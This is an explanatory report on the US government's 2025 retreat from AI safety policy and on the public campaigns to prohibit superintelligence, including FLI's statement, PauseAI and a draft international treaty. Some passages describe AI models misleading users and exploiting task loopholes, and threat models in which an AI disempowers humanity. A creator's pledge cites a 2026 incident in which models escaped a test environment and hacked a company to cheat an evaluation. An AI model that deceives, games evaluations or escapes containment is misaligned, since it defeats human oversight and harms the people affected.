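# Public campaigns against superintelligence after the US government's 2025 retreat from AI safety

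## What changed in Washington in 2025

For about fifteen months before January 2025, the US executive branch treated catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence as a problem for the federal government to work on. Donald Trump's second administration dropped most of that work during 2025 and built its policy around speed and competition with China. Many people who had been pressing officials for safety rules then took their case to the public, with mass-signed statements, opinion polls, protests and calls to members of Congress. Some now ask for a ban on developing superintelligence.

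### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted, define it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, require only that a system greatly exceed people "in virtually all economically relevant domains", and they concede that the field has no agreed definition. The wording matters because pollsters and legislators each pick their own, and a ban on one kind of system may leave another legal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which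 would match people across all cognitive domains, would probably come first. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI too, since an AGI that could do AI research might produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

Loss of control means that AI systems act on goals people did not choose, and people can no longer correct the systems or shut them down. An automated training process sets a model's hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably identify a goal from those weights or edit them to give the model a better one. Companies are also training models to carry out longer and longer tasks, which takes some capacity to pursue goals. Scher and colleagues argue that if a system far more capable than its overseers ended up with the wrong goal, it could permanently disempower humanity. It might cause human extinction deliberately,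 to stop people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. Their evidence is indirect. Current models mislead users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts, and the group infers that controlling far more capable systems will go worse. Researchers disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, which the group cites, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI ever outperforms humans on all tasks.

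### Two ways to press a government

People who want governments to act on these risks can work with officials directly or mobilize voters. Insider policy work includes briefing officials, drafting rules and bills, placing technically trained people in agencies, and advising on how to test models. Most of it happens out of public view, and it depends on expertise, trust and officials who want the help. Public mobilization means building visible support through signatures, polls, protests and constituents' calls until officials feel pressure to act. It can influence officials who never asked for advice, but it gives advocates less say over detail, because a petition has room for only a sentence or two and a useful testing protocol runs to many pages.

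In 2023 and 2024 the insiders had officials to talk to. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. According to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, Biden's order set broad safety, security and civil-rights requirements, including that developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results to the government. Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the US government announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute gave outside researchers a federal counterpart, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. South Korea co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Richards (2025), of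 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, noted that both summits focused on safety and welcomed the later turn away from it.

Almost none of this rested on new legislation, so a new president could cancel most of it with a signature.

### The executive actions

Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once, listing the AI order between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and another on West Bank sanctions. In the opening paragraphs, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

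Three days later, Trump gave his reason in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He directed his science adviser, national security adviser and Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this policy, or propose doing so. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

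On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript. More than 60 nations, including China, signed the summit's pledge on responsible AI development. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, PBS reported.

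On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center stayed inside NIST. Its job was to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not mention loss of control. Its other duties included assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gave the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, that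 the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, six months after Trump ordered it. The plan proposed that agencies find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws, while leaving room for "prudent" ones. It called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and for NIST to cut references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. The later chapters kept some of what insiders cared about, including research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and AI control, and tests of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy,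 reproduces these chapters in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The shift covered military AI as well. Trump's January 20 order gave the national security adviser 45 days to review every Biden-era national security memorandum, including an October 2024 memorandum on AI. The action plan called for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" to keep their global preeminence. It told the Defense Department to list its priority workflows for automation and to move each one over permanently once automation succeeded. It also proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. This part of the plan still addressed safety, but mostly as reliability. For instance, it justified interpretability research on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense.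 It also asked the department to keep refining its existing frameworks for responsible AI.

### The attacks on safety groups and Anthropic

In the autumn, White House officials attacked particular organizations by name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI regulation, and it was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading developers. On October 14, Sacks replied on X to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain, here by burdening rivals with costs that only a large company can bear. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks blaming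 the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and co-author of the action plan, joined in, writing that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to use its influence in California to pass laws for the whole country. He described the safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry over lost influence. Nolan (2025) covered the growing dispute in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm holds a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal in which he agreed with Vance about the benefits of AI. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

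In November, Sacks widened the charge, arguing that public distrust of AI was not organic and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had bought it with about $1 billion from donors in effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives weight to preventing human extinction. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, the funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize.

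Weiss-Blatt's map shows that the money is concentrated, but not that it produced the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If Adelstein is right, Sacks's case is weaker, but the campaigners also have a problem, because the public they want to mobilize is worried about different things.

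### The order against state laws

On December 11, Trump turned Sacks's complaint about a regulatory frenzy in the states into policy. The Senate had voted in July to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so Trump acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

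Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. This request bears most directly on laws like SB 53, which require transparency. He directed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would also override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own purchases of AI.

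### The administration's reasons

Officials' first argument was that AI could benefit the country. Vance said in Paris that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball", as quoted in VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. The action plan's introduction promises new drugs, new materials and high-paying jobs. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without asking first and that government steps in when harm appears. Much of the dispute with safety advocates is about this principle, because people who fear losing control of AI think the harm that would justify stepping in might be impossible to undo.

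The administration repeatedly invoked competition with China. The action plan compared the contest to the space race and held that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Sacks said at a conference in October that China was the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States. On this view, public pessimism about AI is a strategic weakness. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with willfully abandoning the race.

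Officials also distrusted the companies that asked for rules. Vance told the Paris audience that the people who want the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have a market advantage, and Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since a large firm can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a small one. It fits SB 53 less well, because more than one of the big labs should have wanted a law that mainly protected incumbents. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the charge a convenient line for those who want AI development to go faster.

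These arguments rested on a belief that fears about AI's capabilities were dramatically overstated. Many Trump officials held that view in early 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a 2026 column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. By the time the column appeared, a new frontier model had led them to reconsider.

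## The case for a broad public call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, eight days after David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, open for anyone to sign. FLI is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Several hundred prominent people had signed the call at its launch, and over the next year FLI and its allies built a wider campaign around it. They were counting on politicians to restrain AI companies after seeing that people across the political spectrum wanted them to.

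### The two letters of 2023

FLI had already tried an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures, and the signers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Because the letter set a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, anyone could check whether the labs complied. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the letter and faulted it for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

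Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the leaders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that 22 words hardly include more nuance than the letter he had criticized. A more likely reason he signed is that the new statement asked nothing of his company.

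The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* had a different purpose from FLI's letter. CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the others agree, and knows that the others know it too. By that standard the statement worked, and two years later Scher and colleagues still cited it as evidence of a broad consensus in the field. It did not slow anyone down, though, and some newspapers suspected that the executives who signed were doing public relations or seeking regulatory capture, a charge Sacks later made against Anthropic. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit followed about five months after the statement, but it is hard to tell how much either letter contributed to them.

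By 2025, the industry had ignored the precise demand in one campaign letter, and its leaders had signed another that made no demand. FLI tried to write a text that both made a demand and won consensus.

### The sentence and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public has also given its "strong" buy-in. It does not mention GPT-4 or any other model, and it sets no date. A six-month pause ends automatically, but this prohibition would last until both conditions were met, which might take decades or never happen.

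The effect is to move the burden of proof. A company in the United States may now build whatever it likes unless a law forbids it, and the Trump administration's supporters defend this as permissionless innovation. Under FLI's rule, the people who want to build superintelligence would first have to convince scientists and the public. How strong a demand this is depends on whom one asks. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, announced that experts "want to ban it". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. Both quotations come from the press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. (FLI's website now dates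 the release to March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the day of the launch in October.)

FLI did not define "broad scientific consensus" or say who would certify it, and supporters have suggested different standards. AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said that researchers must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, wrote that the risk of everyone dying or of humanity losing control of the future should be very low, though it need not be zero. Scher and colleagues would want the field of alignment research (the study of how to give AI systems the goals people intend) to have a record of solving its problems over several years. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another.

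"Public buy-in" is even vaguer. FLI did not specify whether it meant a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, or whether the public is American or global. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder and executive director, justified the condition by saying that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". That objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would still apply if scientists solved the safety problem. It also gave people who had no opinion about extinction a reason to sign. However, public opinion can change, and a company might win buy-in by making superintelligence look attractive enough. FLI requires both conditions, so public support alone would not lift the ban.

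The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's site, FLI describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, Hardin defined it as AI that does so on "most" of them. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but could not run a business or raise a child might count under Hardin's wording but would not under the site's. If lawmakers copied the site's definition, a company could legally build something very dangerous. FLI can fairly reply that a public statement does not need the precision of a statute, but this means that signing it commits a person to very little about which systems should be prohibited.

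### Who signed

FLI's opening list included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, and five Nobel laureates, which grew to eight by the end of the month. The political signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did two evangelical leaders, the Vatican's AI adviser, Prince Harry, Richard Branson and the musician will.i.am. Some staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

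The mixture of left and right was deliberate. A week earlier, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had described the safety lobby as allies of the left, and having Bannon and Beck on the list makes it harder to dismiss the cause that way. The Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter, and presented AI as one of the few issues on which left and right agree. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that critics used to dismiss superintelligence because mainstream scientists and the public did not take it seriously, and that the range of signers made that harder.

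The signers agreed on the ban more than on the reasons for it. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wrote about human rights and inequality. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and serve ads. This variety helps with the problem Matthew Adelstein raised, that the public worries about jobs and cheating while the donors worry about extinction, because a person can support the ban for either reason. But supporters with different reasons may later want different laws, and some might be content with a law that protected children but did not stop the race to superintelligence.

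The count rose quickly and then slowed. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the morning's list. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of October. The latest total on the statement's own site, which is undated, is 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. The highest figure is 134,015, shown on FLI's letters page in spring 2026. The page already showed that number before it listed a declaration published that March, so FLI was probably not updating the figure continuously. Even the total of 71,390 is more than twice that of the 2023 pause letter.

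The obvious objection to counting signatures is that signing takes almost no effort. FLI verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a data team review the names, which keeps out bots but cannot measure how much a signer cares. A hundred thousand people worldwide are also a tiny share of any electorate. Signatures are better evidence when the signer had something to lose. An OpenAI employee who signs publicly opposes the company's stated goal, and Bannon broke with the technology policy of a president he supports. For everyone else, a signature is at most a first step, which may be why the campaign spent 2026 asking supporters for more.

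### From one sentence to a campaign

In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar nationwide campaign called Protect What's Human. Its goal is "commonsense AI safety rules" at the federal and state level, according to a notice beside Hardin's press release. The wording is milder than a call for prohibition and closer to what state legislators could pass.

The coalition came next, after some 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel in late January. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not told them in advance who else was coming. On March 4, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the result, a set of shared principles. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counselors and caregivers and then in most jobs and decisions, with power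 gathering in unaccountable institutions. Its listed endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign specifically against developing superintelligence. These organizations have members, staff and contacts in Congress, which a list of individual names does not provide.

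On September 15, FLI brought many of them to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers, listed in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), included Senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten, the archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, also spoke. Some speakers wanted to turn worries about jobs, children and mental health into votes in the November midterm elections. Several hundred people attended, according to press reports collected in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

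Sanders and Bannon both wanted Washington to step in, but in ways that are hard to reconcile. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the same two aims as a bill Sanders had announced that month with Representative Greg Casar. Bannon wanted executive action because he thought Congress would take too long. He also wanted the United States to cut China off from American chips. A government could try both at once, but it would be asking China for a major concession while trying to hold back China's industry. Sanders's allies and Bannon's could agree on the October sentence because it did not mention China.

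That same month the campaign turned to a younger audience. Team Human, a pledge that CAIS runs with popular YouTube creators, asks people to support "a global slowdown through international agreements". The banner of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. That figure is the sum of the channels' subscriber counts, including 83 million for the science entertainer Mark Rober, so it presumably counts many people more than once. Subscribers also haven't necessarily signed the pledge. The organizers ask signers for a postal code and use it to send each signature to the signer's own representative. This partly answers the complaint that signatures take little effort, since legislators can see which names come from their districts.

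The creators, like the October signers, signed for a mix of reasons. The maker of the Joseph's Machines channel cited a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation.

The day after the assembly, television stations ran Scripps News's *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). Those millions cannot be people who signed the October sentence, because FLI counted only 134,015 signatures in the spring. They may have signed looser petitions. In *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), for instance, Ekō asks supporters to "Sign The Declaration" and aims for one million names, but the text is about dignity, work and corporate accountability and does not mention superintelligence. The headline may instead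 refer to members of organizations that had endorsed the declaration. Either way, it is weak evidence for how many people have personally asked for a ban.

By late September some heads of state were using similar language, which FLI welcomed while asking for more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) approved of the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Four days later Brakel (2026), FLI's policy director, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. The piece called on the public and governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at once.

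### Why campaigners think visible agreement would work

The case for a public call to prohibit superintelligence begins with the companies, whose leaders have often described the technology as dangerous. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10 to 25%, and note that Musk, who runs a rival lab, has indicated that the race would happen with or without him. Economists call this a collective action problem. Suppose two labs would both rather stop together than race together. Each still does better by continuing, because it gains the lead if the other stops and avoids falling behind if the other continues, so both race. Someone outside has to require everyone to stop, and the campaigners think only governments can.

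This argument gained some support in September 2026, when several of the industry's most powerful executives endorsed a slower pace and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked governments to make a slowdown possible. Team Human cites both as proof that nobody can stop alone. A skeptic like Sacks could answer that incumbents always like rules that keep them ahead of competitors. But a halt would also stop incumbents from building the product they have promised investors, so regulatory capture is a better explanation for a call for licenses than for a call for a halt.

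In late 2025 the people running AI policy in the White House thought fears about superintelligence were overstated and the groups voicing them self-interested. A briefing from one of these groups was unlikely to change their minds, but campaigners hoped that voters could, and believed that voters already agreed with the campaign. In the poll FLI released with its October statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

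Even if most people already agree, another petition can make that agreement common knowledge. A senator may privately worry about superintelligence, and so may most of the senator's voters. But if each of them thinks the worry is fringe, the senator will keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and the silence will reinforce everyone's impression. A public list that includes Hinton, Beck, Rice and a Vatican adviser makes it easier to speak up, because each politician can point to somebody respected on their own side. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, made a related defense of the October text, arguing that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the detailed policies. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Pro-Human Assembly, which fits this theory, though the timing does not show that the assembly caused it.

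The argument is weakest on how public agreement turns into political pressure. Politicians know that people support many policies that don't affect how they vote. A list of signatories can make it safe for a senator to support a ban without making it risky to oppose one, and FLI's turn toward the midterms suggests that its organizers recognized this.

### What a ban would have to contain

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI action plan before leaving the White House, objected to the October sentence on X because the organizers had not explained how a moratorium would work and because it would be very hard to carry out. Alexander defends the sentence but concedes the first point and leaves the details for later. Scher and colleagues have already done some of that work in a demanding draft international agreement, written partly to describe what the prohibition in FLI's sentence "could look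 like in practice".

The proposed agreement avoids the difficulty of defining superintelligence by limiting the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. More operations have generally produced more capable models. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Its drafters estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would prohibit new training runs as large as that of a model already on the market. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

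The rest of the agreement is meant to make those numbers enforceable. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council that other countries could join. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would find existing AI chips through supply chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the machines to check whether anyone was training a new model on them.

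Limits on computing power fail if researchers learn to get the same results with less of it, so the coalition would also restrict research on more efficient general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt" its project by other means.

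The two largest AI powers have to act together because a halt by one would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, the group estimates, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the delay might last a couple of years. The group acknowledges that a halt would mean losing the benefits of better AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse. It argues that the present course is worse than the risk of surveillance abuse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. It also concedes that the political will does not exist, and proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

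The draft weakens Ball's objection that a ban is an empty wish, because it shows that a government could adopt thresholds, inspections and penalties. But it also strengthens the objection by showing how much the thirty-word statement leaves out. Hardin told the public that the signers were asking for "secure innovation" rather than a slowdown of AI. Scher and colleagues would stop general-purpose AI from advancing, potentially for decades, and restrict what scientists may study. Many people who signed the October statement may not want that, and the campaign has not asked them.

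### The closing window

Supporters of a public call argue that if campaigners wait until opinion and technology are clearer, governments may lose the ability to enforce a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains how that could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft agreement, so the paper is a case for the plan by one of its designers, but its argument does not depend on thinking that governments should impose a ban today.

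Efficiency is the clearest example. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft agreement's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. At 3 times a year, a capability that today needs a training run just large enough to be prohibited would fall below the lower threshold, where training is not monitored, in a little over four years. At 60 times a year, it would take less than fourteen months. Governments could lower the thresholds in response, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of machines, and perhaps eventually home computers.

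Delay also makes AI chips harder to find. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the computing power, so officials could find it if they started now. Each year of sales and smuggling puts more chips in more places. Barnett also worries that governments that foresee a ban might stockpile chips in secret.

Building a dangerous model would be the hardest mistake to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, the size of an ordinary laptop's drive. Even if a government ordered a company to delete such a model, it might never be able to prove to a rival that no copies remained. This is why FLI and its allies insist on prohibiting development, although a rule about releasing finished models would be far easier to pass.

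Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Most of the political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a country's refusal to admit inspectors, are reversible. Algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models are almost impossible to undo. This supports the campaigners' case, since it implies that political change is still possible but has to come before the technical changes. However, Barnett also lists society's growing dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. People who rely on a technology every day may be less willing to restrain it, so the support that FLI measured in 2025 may not last.

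Barnett admits that nobody knows when the window will close. Altman said in September 2025 that superintelligence might arrive within five years, and other forecasts differ, so a campaigner cannot prove that next year will be too late. Barnett therefore favors acting conservatively, but the paper recommends measures more modest than a ban. It says governments should take steps now that cost relatively little and keep the option of restraint open. Many of the same tools would also support milder rules, because even an official who only wants to enforce a safety standard on large training runs needs to know where the chips are.

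## The case for grassroots pause activism

Grassroots organizers share the Future of Life Institute's goal of stopping the race to superintelligence, but they think a government will act only if it hears from the same citizens repeatedly, because the AI industry never stops lobbying. People sign an open letter once, whereas repeated pressure requires members whom organizers can recruit, train and call on. These groups therefore put their effort into local chapters, protests and meetings with legislators.

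### PauseAI's origins and demands

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Joseph Miller, who now directs the British branch, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that "just the two of us" attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. By October 2023 PauseAI was planning protests in seven places across six countries, which it billed in *tomorrow the largest ai safety protest ever* as the largest on AI safety to date.

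PauseAI now works as a federation. The British, French and German branches raise their own money, while PauseAI Global coordinates them and funds new ones. PauseAI US is fully independent. Their budgets are small compared with the Future of Life Institute's multimillion-dollar campaign. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in early 2026 the global body could fund it only until the end of June. At the time, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up when asked.

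PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the development of AI beyond the current state of the art. In its call for a Brussels demonstration in February 2026, PauseAI asked the European Union to open the negotiations and made ending the pause conditional on progress in safety research. An international AI safety agency would decide when more powerful systems could go ahead. A large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would let weaker states bargain for a share of the benefits. PauseAI leaves the enforcement clauses to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

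Like the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, this pause has no fixed end, but it would begin sooner, with the next generation of models. It doesn't require defining superintelligence. The British branch also supports smaller measures, such as making developers liable for harm, partly to build its credibility. Its organizers think the group's name will keep them from quietly dropping the main demand.

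### How members are supposed to produce a pause

PauseAI UK's strategy assumes that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that more of them will become worried as the systems improve. The branch therefore leaves most of the persuading to others and expects AI progress to bring in recruits. It concentrates on having a local group, a training session and a protest ready for them.

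Events in September 2026 seemed to support the case for grassroots activism. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Foot gave the shorter period of "by the end of the decade". Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, Foot reported, and in mid-September its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street.

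Miller's branch, PauseAI UK, imagines two ways such recruits could force a pause. One copies the US sugar lobby, which wins because a few producers care intensely about a policy that most voters ignore. The branch would need 10,000 dedicated volunteers, counted as anyone who gives five hours a month, with about 20 in each constituency ready to email their member of Parliament and attend meetings together. With 650 constituencies, 20 in each would take 13,000. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the staff PauseAI UK had in early 2026, and about 50% with a staff of ten.

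The other way depends on a disaster that is serious but survivable. Millions of people would feel in danger, a million would march on Westminster, and the prime minister would have to open treaty negotiations. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, an ally of the group, multiplied a 50% chance that protests keep growing by a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds, and got 0.5%. Miller objected that a government is far more likely to respond after a disaster, and he put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the government then acted half the time, the result would be 7.5%. Nobody has the data to choose between these numbers, and most of the gap comes from different guesses about how politicians would behave after a shock. Even a huge march does not guarantee a change in policy. In February 2003 at least 750,000 people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq,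 and Britain joined the invasion the following month.

### ControlAI and the legislators

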